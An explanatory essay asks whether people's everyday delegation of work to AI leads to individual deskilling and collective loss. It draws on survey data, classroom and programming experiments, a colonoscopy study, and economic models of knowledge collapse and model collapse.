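# Individual responsibility for AI dependence: do everyday decisions to delegate work to AI add up to a collective risk?

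## What is AI dependence, and what is being asked of the individual?

AI dependence is a state in which a person or group can no longer do a task acceptably without AI, or could regain the ability only with great difficulty. A student who cannot structure an essay without a chatbot is dependent, and so is a company where nobody remembers how to make the sales forecast by hand. People usually become dependent through a series of small decisions, most of them sensible. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such decisions add up to a loss for everyone, and whether that gives any one person a moral reason to decide differently.

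An imaginary analyst at a retailer spends four hours every Monday writing a report on the past week's sales. She starts giving the figures and a few notes to an AI system, which drafts the report, and the job now takes one hour. Her manager likes the new reports and she leaves work on time. In the first months she rewrites most of the paragraphs. Later she changes a word here and there, and after a year she only skims. Then the service goes down one Monday and she finds that she cannot write the report. She no longer knows which figures matter, what order to put them in, or how she used to notice that a number looked wrong. She lost the skill through about fifty separate decisions to save three hours, without ever deciding to give it up.

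### Use, delegation, reliance and dependence

Use is the broadest of these terms. The analyst uses AI even if she only asks it what a spreadsheet function does. Delegation means handing a task, or the judgement within it, to an AI system. She delegates the drafting from the start, but she delegates the judgement later, when she stops deciding for herself that the fall in shoe sales belongs in the opening paragraph. Reliance means counting on the help. Once she has filled the three free hours with other work, an outage would wreck her Monday, though she could still write the report by staying late. She becomes dependent when she could no longer write it without AI, even with the extra time.

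In between, she was deskilled. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because one does not practise the task. A new hire who succeeds her and delegates from the first day ends up just as dependent, without ever having had the skill.

Some real cases are hard to classify as reliance or dependence. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) includes an interview with Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old associate in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida. He turns to an AI assistant on his phone roughly every hour, for questions about supplies he does not know well. "I think my job would suffer if I couldn't," he said. This is at least reliance. Whether it is dependence is unclear, because the interview does not establish, for example, whether a colleague or a catalogue could answer the same questions in reasonable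 time. A teacher interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) has chatbots rewrite her notes to parents, but she still checks the result and has it edited again if it is not quite right.

Dependence is often harmless. Most adults could not calculate a square root by hand, but this does them no harm because calculators are cheap, many firms make them, and anyone who expects an answer of about 50 will notice one of 5,000. Dependence on electricity is riskier, since whole cities rely on it and a long outage can kill people. Societies accept that risk because hospitals keep generators and enough engineers still understand the grid to repair it.

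Dependence becomes serious when people have no fallback if the tool fails, or cannot check its output when it works. The analyst lost both the fallback and the ability to check, because spotting a wrong number in a draft takes much the same knowledge as writing the draft. A rival AI service could give her a fallback by noon. She could compare its draft with the usual one to see where they disagree, but she would still not know which was right.

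### How many people use AI, and for what

The analyst is one of many workers who use AI. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports survey results from the polling firm Gallup for the second quarter of 2026. Of all US workers, 52 percent used AI in their role, 30 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 15 percent used it daily. Among those who used AI, the most common use was writing and editing (51 percent), followed by search or research (49 percent).

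Surveys with narrower questions give lower numbers. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, based on a representative survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed respondents used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent the previous November. However, they used it for only 6.3 percent of total work hours, and it saved time equal to 2.2 percent of those hours. If the total includes the hours of people who don't use AI, the average user saved around two hours in a forty-hour week. The analyst's figure of three hours is therefore somewhat high but plausible.

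AI use outside work is at least as widespread. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, based on a February 2026 survey, reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In the same survey, 42 percent of adults used them to search for information, 20 percent for medical advice, 13 percent for news and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a US panel and found that health and medicine was the most common topic, the main subject of about one conversation in ten. The panellists volunteered to share their conversations, so they may not be typical.

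The only worldwide usage figures come from the AI companies themselves. Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, reported a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. The true number may be lower because OpenAI admits it can count the same person twice if they use multiple accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

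OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into three kinds: "asking", where the user wants information or clarification; "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task; and "expressing", where the user wants neither. "Doing" is close to delegation, and it is the most common kind in messages about work, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. But this category probably misses some of the delegation that matters most here, because a person who asks what she ought to do may be handing over a judgement without asking for any output.

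Such requests are common. In OpenAI's data, practical advice makes up 28.1 percent of all requests, while writing has fallen from 34 to 21 percent since July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Because many more people now use chatbots, the smaller share need not mean less writing. Decision-making is the largest category of work requests in the United States, at 21.6 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). These percentages don't distinguish people who ask for help but decide for themselves from people who do as the chatbot suggests.

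People delegate a great deal to AI without a manager asking them to. Work accounts for 32.2 percent of ChatGPT requests from consumer accounts, down from 51.6 percent, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). The real share of work is higher because OpenAI leaves business accounts out of the data.

None of these figures measures dependence. Workers who rely on AI and workers who depend on it look the same in a survey, and often can't tell which they are until the service fails. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users at work say they now spend less time searching and writing, yet most report no change in mental effort. This is only weak evidence that they haven't stopped thinking, since the analyst would have given the same answer for most of her year.

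### From private loss to collective loss

An employer can replace one analyst who forgets how to write a sales report, but would struggle to if most analysts forgot. The worry about AI dependence concerns losses at that scale. The most obvious is a loss of skill across a profession, which would leave too few people who can do the work unaided, check it, or teach it to beginners. Experiments can test whether AI use weakens skill in the first place.

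Shared knowledge could shrink too. When a figure puzzled the analyst, she used to ring the warehouse and put what she learned in the report, where others could read it. Now that an AI drafts the report from the spreadsheet, she no longer makes the call, and the draft lacks what she would have learned. If few people find things out first-hand, everyone has less to draw on, including the people who build AI systems from human writing.

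The third loss at issue is human influence. Suppose the analyst's manager also delegates, and has an AI system summarise the report and recommend which shops to close. People still sign the decision, but no one at the firm supplied the reasons for it. If many firms and public offices worked this way, people might have less say over how their society runs, even though no one chose that outcome.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. Externalities can be good, as when Walinski's customers get better answers because he uses AI. Harmful externalities can produce a collective action problem, in which each person does best by acting one way, but everyone is worse off when all act that way.

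In a small example with made-up numbers, the analyst and one colleague write similar reports and catch mistakes in each other's work. Delegating to AI saves whoever does it three hours a week, but both lose two hours a week because that person's checking gets worse and errors spread further before anyone finds them. Each cell of the table gives the weekly hours gained or lost by the analyst, then by her colleague, compared with a week in which both write their own reports.

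| | Colleague writes | Colleague delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst writes** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **Analyst delegates** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If her colleague writes, the analyst gains an hour by delegating. If her colleague delegates, the analyst loses one hour by delegating too and two hours by writing. She is better off delegating in either case, and so is her colleague. So they both delegate, and each ends up an hour worse off than if neither had.

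The two hours the colleague loses are the externality, but an externality alone does not make a collective action problem. If delegating saved five hours instead of three, each would still impose two hours on the other, but both would finish the week an hour ahead and neither would want to go back. If delegating saves a person *g* hours and takes *c* hours from each member of a group of *n* people, herself included, she gains by delegating when *g* is greater than *c*. If everyone delegates, everyone is worse off when *g* is less than *n* times *c*. The collective action problem arises when both conditions hold, and the range of values that meet both widens as the group grows. Among a thousand people, if each person's choice to delegate saves her three hours and takes eleven seconds from every member, all of them end up worse off when everyone delegates, even though nobody would notice a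 loss of eleven seconds. Economists' formal models are more elaborate, but they have to account for the same gap between what benefits one person and what benefits everyone.

Harm that falls only on the user has a different structure. Suppose that delegating dulled the analyst's skill but did her colleague no harm. She might still be making a mistake, giving up an ability she will want later to save hours now, and if a million people did the same, the total harm would be very large. But each of them could escape it by changing her own habits, whatever the others did, and nobody else would be better off. Walther (2026) warns in *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?* that relying too much on AI will hurt both individuals and organisations in the long run. The harm to individuals gives them a reason to be prudent, but other people have grounds for complaint only if the harm reaches them,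 as it does when a whole organisation suffers for its members' habits.

### Blame, duty and reasons

If the costs do spill over, what follows for the analyst depends on the kind of responsibility in question. Backward-looking responsibility is blame or praise for what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring about or prevent something in future. The distinction is central to *The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021), which examines how far citizens and consumers ought to help steer the development of AI and borrows five principles from climate ethics for sharing out that task. Its examples include avoiding applications that sell user data to questionable businesses. The paper is not about dependence, but the distinction applies there too.

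The analyst is hard to blame because she broke no rule, her manager approved, and she could not easily have seen the loss coming. She may still have a forward-looking responsibility, since people can owe help with problems they did not cause. Now that she knows about the loss, perhaps she ought to write one report a month unaided, or make sure the new hire learns to.

Persson and Hedlund add, however, that anyone who accepts that a person has a responsibility must also accept that she has a corresponding degree of influence over it. The analyst does not set her own deadlines and has no say in how AI companies design their products. So either her share of the responsibility is small, or those who want her to take on more must give her more influence.

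The strength of the claim on her also matters. A moral reason counts for or against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. An all-things-considered duty is what a person must do once she has weighed everything. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but someone who passes a road accident on the way ought to stop and help. Similarly, the analyst might have some reason to write her own report but no duty to, because she needs the three hours for a sick parent or because her workload leaves no room. The claim that she has a reason to hold back is modest, and showing that people may often use AI with a clear conscience does not refute it. A critic would have to show that her one report carries no weight at all.

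Some hold that a person who foresees a collective loss has a moral reason not to add to it, even when her part is too small for anyone to notice. Others hold that she has no such reason if her restraint would change nothing, and that the responsibility belongs to the companies, employers and governments whose decisions do make a difference.

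## Does relying on AI weaken the people who rely on it?

The analyst who forgot how to write her report is invented, but researchers have looked for the same effect in real students, programmers and doctors. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the word "deskilling" refers to several different outcomes.

If the AI service had failed in the analyst's second week of using it, she would have performed worse without it but lost no skill, because the report had always taken her four hours. By the end of the year she had lost the skill, while the new hire had never learned it. Either woman may also put less effort into her Mondays, but that alone doesn't show whether she can do the work without the tool.

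These outcomes call for different tests. To detect a failure to learn, researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, and neither group can use AI during the test. To detect a lost skill, they have to compare the same people's unaided work before and after a period of AI use, ideally alongside similar people who never had the tool. A drop in output on the day people lose access to the tool is not evidence that they failed to learn or lost a skill.

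### Learning with AI, then working without it

In one of the most careful tests of learning, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 210 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, attended two computer lab sessions about a week apart. In the first session, each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on it. In randomly chosen labs, students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while students in the other labs could not use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. In the second session, they took a longer test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

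Students without AI got 56.3 percent of the first test right, and those with AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher. That gain, 0.25 standard deviations, would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. After a week the lead had shrunk to 3.7 points, or 0.20 standard deviations according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 0.27).

An ordinary chatbot with no safeguards did not stop these students from learning and probably helped them, though how much is less clear. Students who had used AI were more likely to cheat on the test that followed, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about 40 percent of the immediate gain. The lead a week later is only marginally significant. Students with low grades gained the most at first (0.40 standard deviations), but almost none of that gain remained after a week (0.03). Half an hour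 with a new topic is also very different from regular use over a year.

An experiment in high-school maths by Bastani and colleagues (2025) produced the opposite result. Some students practised with an open version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld solutions, and some with no AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with open access did better than those with no AI during practice, but worse on a later exam without AI. Contractor and Reyes put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. Students who used the hint-giving version avoided this loss but learned no more than those with no AI. A likely reason for the difference from Middlebury is that maths practice consists of working out answers, so a student who asks for the answer skips the practice. Middlebury students most commonly used ChatGPT to explain concepts.

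Programmers learning on the job can also skip practice by using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers coding tasks that required a software library they did not know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The sample was small, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Still, the AI group learned less, since neither group knew the library beforehand and both took the same quiz without AI.

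### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes. One found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, describes one in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes one at the University of Maryland.

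| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors |
| **Duration** | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| **Role of the AI** | Pairs of pupils worked with it in lessons that teachers had planned | A chat window beside practice exercises | An optional assistant on the course website |
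| **Actual use** | 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours requested | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever tried it |
| **Effect, in standard deviations** | Maths scores up 0.26 | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 a year | Final grades down 0.37 |

In Sierra Leone the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked through it in pairs with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had found. Pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5 percent of conversations, and Gemini gave full solutions in about 2 percent of its messages. The size of the gain is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), and pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google was testing its own product, although it hired an outside firm to write and run the exams. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices,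 the pair work and the newly planned lessons.

The Tennessee tutor, Khanmigo, also withholds answers, but pupils mostly ignored it. Even in sessions where pupils got something wrong, the median pupil messaged the tutor just 17 percent of the time, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from the same practice website without any AI. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against AI tutoring. In a follow-up by Oreopoulos and colleagues that better isolates the AI's effect, more than 6,000 pupils used the same practice software, some with an AI tutor and some without. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practised, though the difference was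 only marginally statistically significant.

In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor changed a setting, and few did. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11 percent involved practice or preparing for tests. Students in classes with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, a drop of 0.90 standard deviations in sections of the same course. Liu and colleagues suspect that the AI replaced activities that would have taught the students more.

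That explanation doesn't fit the usage figures well. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that a tool hardly anyone opened should have had hardly any effect. Across all the courses in the trial, including those without a matching section, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations. If the whole loss came from the 15 percent of students who tried the assistant, their grades would have fallen by almost two standard deviations on average, enough to move a median student into the bottom 3 percent. A few chatbot sessions are unlikely to have done that. The official assistant may have encouraged students to use other chatbots more freely, or, with only 30 instructors, the stricter graders may have ended up in the AI group by chance. The Maryland result is a reason to be cautious about handing out chatbots without a plan, but it is weak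 evidence that using one makes students do worse.

Other trials at universities and schools suggest that AI can help students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) in classes where instructors built their own AI tools. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not have had an AI write their answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi with 165 British pupils. Pupils solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics after help from an AI whose messages a human tutor checked, compared with 60.7 percent after help from human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions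 test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

These trials show that using AI doesn't always weaken people. They provide much less evidence about the analyst, because she uses AI to avoid doing the work herself, while a tutor is meant to make the student do it.

### Skilled people who stop practising

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced such a system. It compares 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the system arrived and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients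 before and 22.4 percent after.

This is the right way to test for a lost skill, since it compares doctors' unaided work before and after they used AI. If the fall is real, some patients went home with growths that the same doctors would have caught a few months earlier. But the study is observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The two groups of patients may have differed in their risk, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Without similar clinics that never had AI, nobody can tell how much the rate would have fallen anyway. The data support Contractor and Reyes's description of "patterns consistent with deskilling", but not their stronger claim elsewhere that the study shows AI assistance leads to skill deterioration.

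If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become worse at spotting growths, or they may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and paid less attention when there were none. A lapse of attention might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill could need retraining. Three months of data cannot show which happened.

Positive results from observational studies need the same caution. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Arizona pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But keen pupils practise more, and they might have done better with any software.

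There is little other research on how experts lose skills. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, calls for long-term studies of whether experienced developers lose skills. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Their search would have missed work in medical and education journals, but it suggests that the researchers who build these systems have hardly studied the problem.

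Companies' usage data cannot fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data cover huge numbers of people but show how people use the abilities they already have, not whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire new abilities, but only for small groups over short periods. Nobody has yet followed a large group of workers like the analyst through several years of delegation and then tested them without AI.

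### Does offloading free people for better things?

Lower effort while using AI is easier to detect than lasting effects. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which they switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided or the reverse, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects. Its main result is also what one would expect of any labour-saving tool, since someone who adds up figures with a calculator thinks less about the sum.

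Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to reduce mental work, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Defenders of delegation argue that attention is limited, so putting less into one task leaves more for others. On this view, the analyst gave up an ability to write reports in exchange for three hours a week in which she could learn to negotiate with suppliers, and a test of her report writing measures only what she lost.

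The Middlebury experiment gives this argument some support. Students with AI worked as long as the others but spent about a minute less on drafting, out of eleven, and seemed to spend that minute reading and searching. They also learned more, and Contractor and Reyes attribute about a fifth of the gain to the change in how students spent their time, though the estimates are rough. In an experiment with 334 university students, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) likewise found that AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading.

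CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes at the University of Massachusetts with the same lectures, assignments and exams. One class could use AI, with guidance and a duty to disclose it, and the other could not. Exam scores did not differ measurably. In the instructor's own account, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, the students with AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation. Two classes are a small sample, but if the result holds, some of the effort that AI saves was teaching students little.

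The argument fails when people hand AI the work they need to practise. Bastani's maths students with open access to GPT-4 used it to avoid solving problems themselves, and later did worse at solving them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not even save much time. In the Maryland trial, students took part less in their courses and did not get better grades. They may have spent the time on other subjects or on a job, but the trial did not measure this.

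The defenders' case depends on people who delegate one skill becoming better at a different one, which none of these experiments tested. For the analyst, it would also depend on whether she still needs the old skill, because getting better at negotiating will not help her notice that the AI has put last year's figures in this year's column.

### Which patterns of use do damage

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. At Middlebury, students who mainly asked ChatGPT for explanations or feedback scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the first test. Those who mainly had it draft text handed in much better essays that day. When they wrote without AI a week later, they did no better or worse than students who had never had it, so they had learned nothing extra from the better essays.

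Programmers show a similar split. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, those who left the coding to the AI did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it conceptual questions did about as well as people without AI. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, a study of coding classes by Lehmann and colleagues also found that students tended to learn more when they sought explanations, but not when they sought solutions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them also qualified for supervised contests that ban AI. The records fit the idea that people who use AI to support their practice qualify for these contests, while those who use it instead of practising drop out.

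In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have learned more with any tool. Bastani's experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned students to one of two versions of GPT-4. Only the students whose version would give them the answer ended up worse off, so the kind of help caused the difference.

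Relying on AI is most clearly harmful when people have it produce the answer in a task meant to teach them how to produce it themselves. Beginners are most at risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Asking for an explanation, or for a hint after a failed attempt, appears to do no harm and often helps. For experts, the most likely danger is delegating a judgement so regularly that they rarely make it unaided, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one observational study of colonoscopy. Delegating a task does little harm if the person no longer needs the skill, either for its own sake or to check the result.

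Any duty to limit AI use would therefore cover particular uses, not AI in general. The analyst can ask an AI system why returns rose last week, or have it correct her spelling, without much risk to her skill. The risk is larger when she lets it decide every Monday which figures matter, and larger still for the new hire if she has never made that decision herself.

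## How can choices that help each user leave everyone worse off?

In the example of the analyst and her colleague, the two hours a week that each lost when the other delegated were an assumption. Three papers from 2026 use models to explain how such a loss could arise. In one, people who get good advice stop adding to what everyone knows. In another, AI gets worse as more people use it. In the third, the loss comes from mistakes that nobody checks. These models can establish the conditions under which a collective loss could arise, but not that one is happening.

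### Good advice and the shared stock of knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. One is general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. The other is context-specific knowledge about a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's plans. Each is worth more when combined with the other, and in the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't know what causes them cannot treat the patient.

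People gain specific and general knowledge through the same effort. When the analyst called the warehouse about an odd figure, she found out why returns had risen that week and also learned something about returns in general. Economists would call the first a private signal and the second a public one. The private signal improves her own report. The public signal adds to a stock of knowledge that anyone can use later, but her contribution is too small to give her a reason to call. So even without AI, people learn less than would be best for everyone.

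Suppose that an AI system gives each person accurate advice about her own case but adds nothing to general knowledge. The advice covers much of what the analyst would have found out herself, so her own effort brings her less and she cuts back. This doesn't harm her, because she gets a good answer for less work. But everyone else cuts back too, so people add less to the public stock of knowledge, while what is already there goes out of date as the world changes. The next group of people inherits a smaller stock, which makes their own learning less useful, so they learn even less.

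Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock, *X*, by how precisely people can estimate the general facts. If one group's effort adds *E* to it, and changes in the world add an amount *d* of uncertainty, the next group inherits a stock *X′* given by

1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *d*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *d* is 0.1, the stock is 5 and effort adds 5. Then 1/*X′* is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the stock stays at 5. If AI leads people to halve their effort, the stock drops to about 4.3 for the next group. It would settle at 3.9 if effort then held steady, but effort falls further because a smaller stock gives people less reason to learn.

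Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it brings them less. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and the critical value in the model is 4. At that value, people would cut their effort by about a third if extra effort brought 10 percent less. Below it, the stock shrinks as AI improves but always settles above zero.

The figure of 4 comes from what happens when the stock is nearly gone. Each time the stock then halves, the effort needed to keep it at its new level falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort each time, so it eventually exceeds what is needed and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

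When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. As long as the AI is not too accurate, there is a tipping point. A society that starts with more general knowledge than this settles at a high level, while one that starts with less eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level, until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. In this state, called knowledge collapse, the AI's advice is as accurate as ever, but nobody knows enough to use it.

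Welfare can start to fall well before that. More accurate AI improves decisions immediately but reduces the stock of general knowledge that later decisions draw on. As accuracy rises, the added benefit shrinks because advice that is already very good has little room to improve. The added loss grows because each further reduction in general knowledge does more harm when little is left. Long-run welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a peak and then falls. This result holds only if people know a certain amount about their own case to begin with. The peak can also be at zero accuracy, in which case even slightly accurate advice does harm in the long run.

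Sharing knowledge more widely always helps in this model, though not by much. In very large communities, the precision of AI advice at which knowledge collapses grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool what they learn. To withstand AI advice twice as precise, a community of a thousand would need to grow to roughly a million.

Everyone in the model receives AI advice and chooses only how much to find out for herself. Someone who wanted to spare others the loss could therefore keep using AI. The analyst, for example, could let it draft the report and still call the warehouse. But her calls would make no measurable difference, because the model treats each person's contribution as infinitely small.

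The largest gap is that nobody knows the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure it, and that it probably varies a great deal. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can face lawsuits, so they may keep learning however good the advice gets. People are more likely to cut their effort sharply when they see it only as a means to an end and nobody monitors it. The analyst's job was like that because her manager saw the report but not the phone calls.

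Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may put the time they save into other work that adds to public knowledge. If most did, the model's main mechanism would fail. They add that Socrates warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and that this warning and later ones about printing and calculators proved wrong. They treat this history as a reason for caution but not a refutation, because those tools stored or passed on people's reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

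One test they propose would not show whether the model is right. They expect AI's advice to get worse in any field that has passed the tipping point, and say the model is wrong on this point if the advice doesn't. But the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of the advice fixed, so a field could lose its general knowledge while the advice stayed just as good.

### AI that gets worse as more people use it

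Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, examine how people could end up worse off because the AI itself gets worse. Developers train AI models on text from the internet, and AI now writes some of that text. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of earlier ones. Baumann and colleagues assume that AI gets worse at a task as more people use it for that task, and work out how people would respond.

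In the "collaboration game", people meet in pairs to produce something together, such as a report. Each can do her part by hand, have AI do it, or do nothing. Work by hand is worth *b*. AI work takes less effort but is worth only *b* − *mx*, where *x* is the share of people who use AI and *m* is the strength of model collapse. Each partner gets half the combined value of their work. People copy whoever is doing better, until nobody gains by switching.

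In one example, *b* is 4.5, work by hand takes 2 units of effort and AI work takes 1.5. Without AI, everyone works by hand, because a person gets 2.25 from her own work and puts in only 2. Her partner's work brings her another 2.25, so everyone ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

Now AI becomes available, with *m* = 2. The first person to use it produces work worth almost 4.5 and saves half a unit of effort, so her gain from her own part rises from 0.25 to nearly 0.75. As others follow, the AI gets worse. Once half the population uses it, AI work is worth 4.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5. A user then gets 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 from her own part, the same as someone who works by hand, so people stop switching. The average piece of work is now worth 4 and the average effort is 1.75, which leaves everyone with 2.25 instead of 2.5.

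If *m* is only 0.4, AI work is still worth 4.1 when everyone uses AI. A user gets 2.05 − 1.5 = 0.55 from her own part, more than the 0.25 she would get without AI, so everyone uses it. Each ends up with 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6, which is 0.1 more than if no one used it.

If a share *x* of people use AI, average welfare in this example is 2.5 + 0.5*x* − *mx*², which is the result without AI, plus the effort saved, minus the quality lost. The table uses this formula to compare the share who end up using AI with the share that would be best for everyone.

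| Strength of collapse (*m*) | Share who end up using AI | Average welfare | Best share | Welfare at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2.60 | 62.5% | 2.66 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 25% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.25 | 12.5% | 2.53 |

The damage is greatest at *m* = 1 and smaller at *m* = 2, because AI that deteriorates faster drives people back to working by hand sooner. In this example, when *m* is above 0.25, too many people use AI, even where they gain from it overall. Below that, it is best for everyone to use it, and everyone does. Baumann and colleagues write that for any job worth keeping some people in, society would be better off with no generative AI at all. That is true in their model if the alternative is the share of users that results when people decide for themselves. If society could choose the share, the best choice would never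 be zero, and at *m* = 2 it would be an eighth of the population.

Their main theorem is that welfare always falls when a population that used to work by hand settles into a mixture of AI users and people who still work by hand. Those who still work by hand get as much from their own work as before, but they are worse off because they get less from their partners, some of whom now hand in worse work. AI users do exactly as well as people who work by hand, because otherwise people would still be switching, so the AI users are worse off too.

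Baumann and colleagues conclude that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm. This conclusion depends on everyone in their model being identical, so that only AI's decline keeps anyone working without it. Real people differ in how well they write and how much they enjoy it, and some would keep writing without AI even if it never got worse.

One person's decision to stop using AI has little effect here. If an AI user in the population with *m* = 2 goes back to writing without it, she loses nothing, since both ways of working are equally beneficial. But the AI then improves very slightly, someone else finds it worth using, and the share of users returns to half.

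Baumann and colleagues also consider how using AI for one task might lead people to use it for another out of habit. They imagine people who divide their time between "busy-work", such as transcribing meetings, and "poetry", which includes fiction and journalism. Without AI, nobody would do the busy-work, but people would still write the poetry. AI stays good enough at busy-work to be worth using, but quickly gets worse at poetry as its output enters the training data. If people choose separately for each task, AI raises welfare in busy-work and lowers it in poetry. But if habits are so strong that anyone who uses AI for one task uses it for both, then the more busy-work people have, the more of them use AI for poetry.

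In the paper's example, with time split evenly between busy-work and poetry, the habit lowers average welfare from 1.34 to 0.95. If people chose separately for each task, all of them would use AI for busy-work and 40 percent would use it for poetry. With the habit, 93 percent use it for both.

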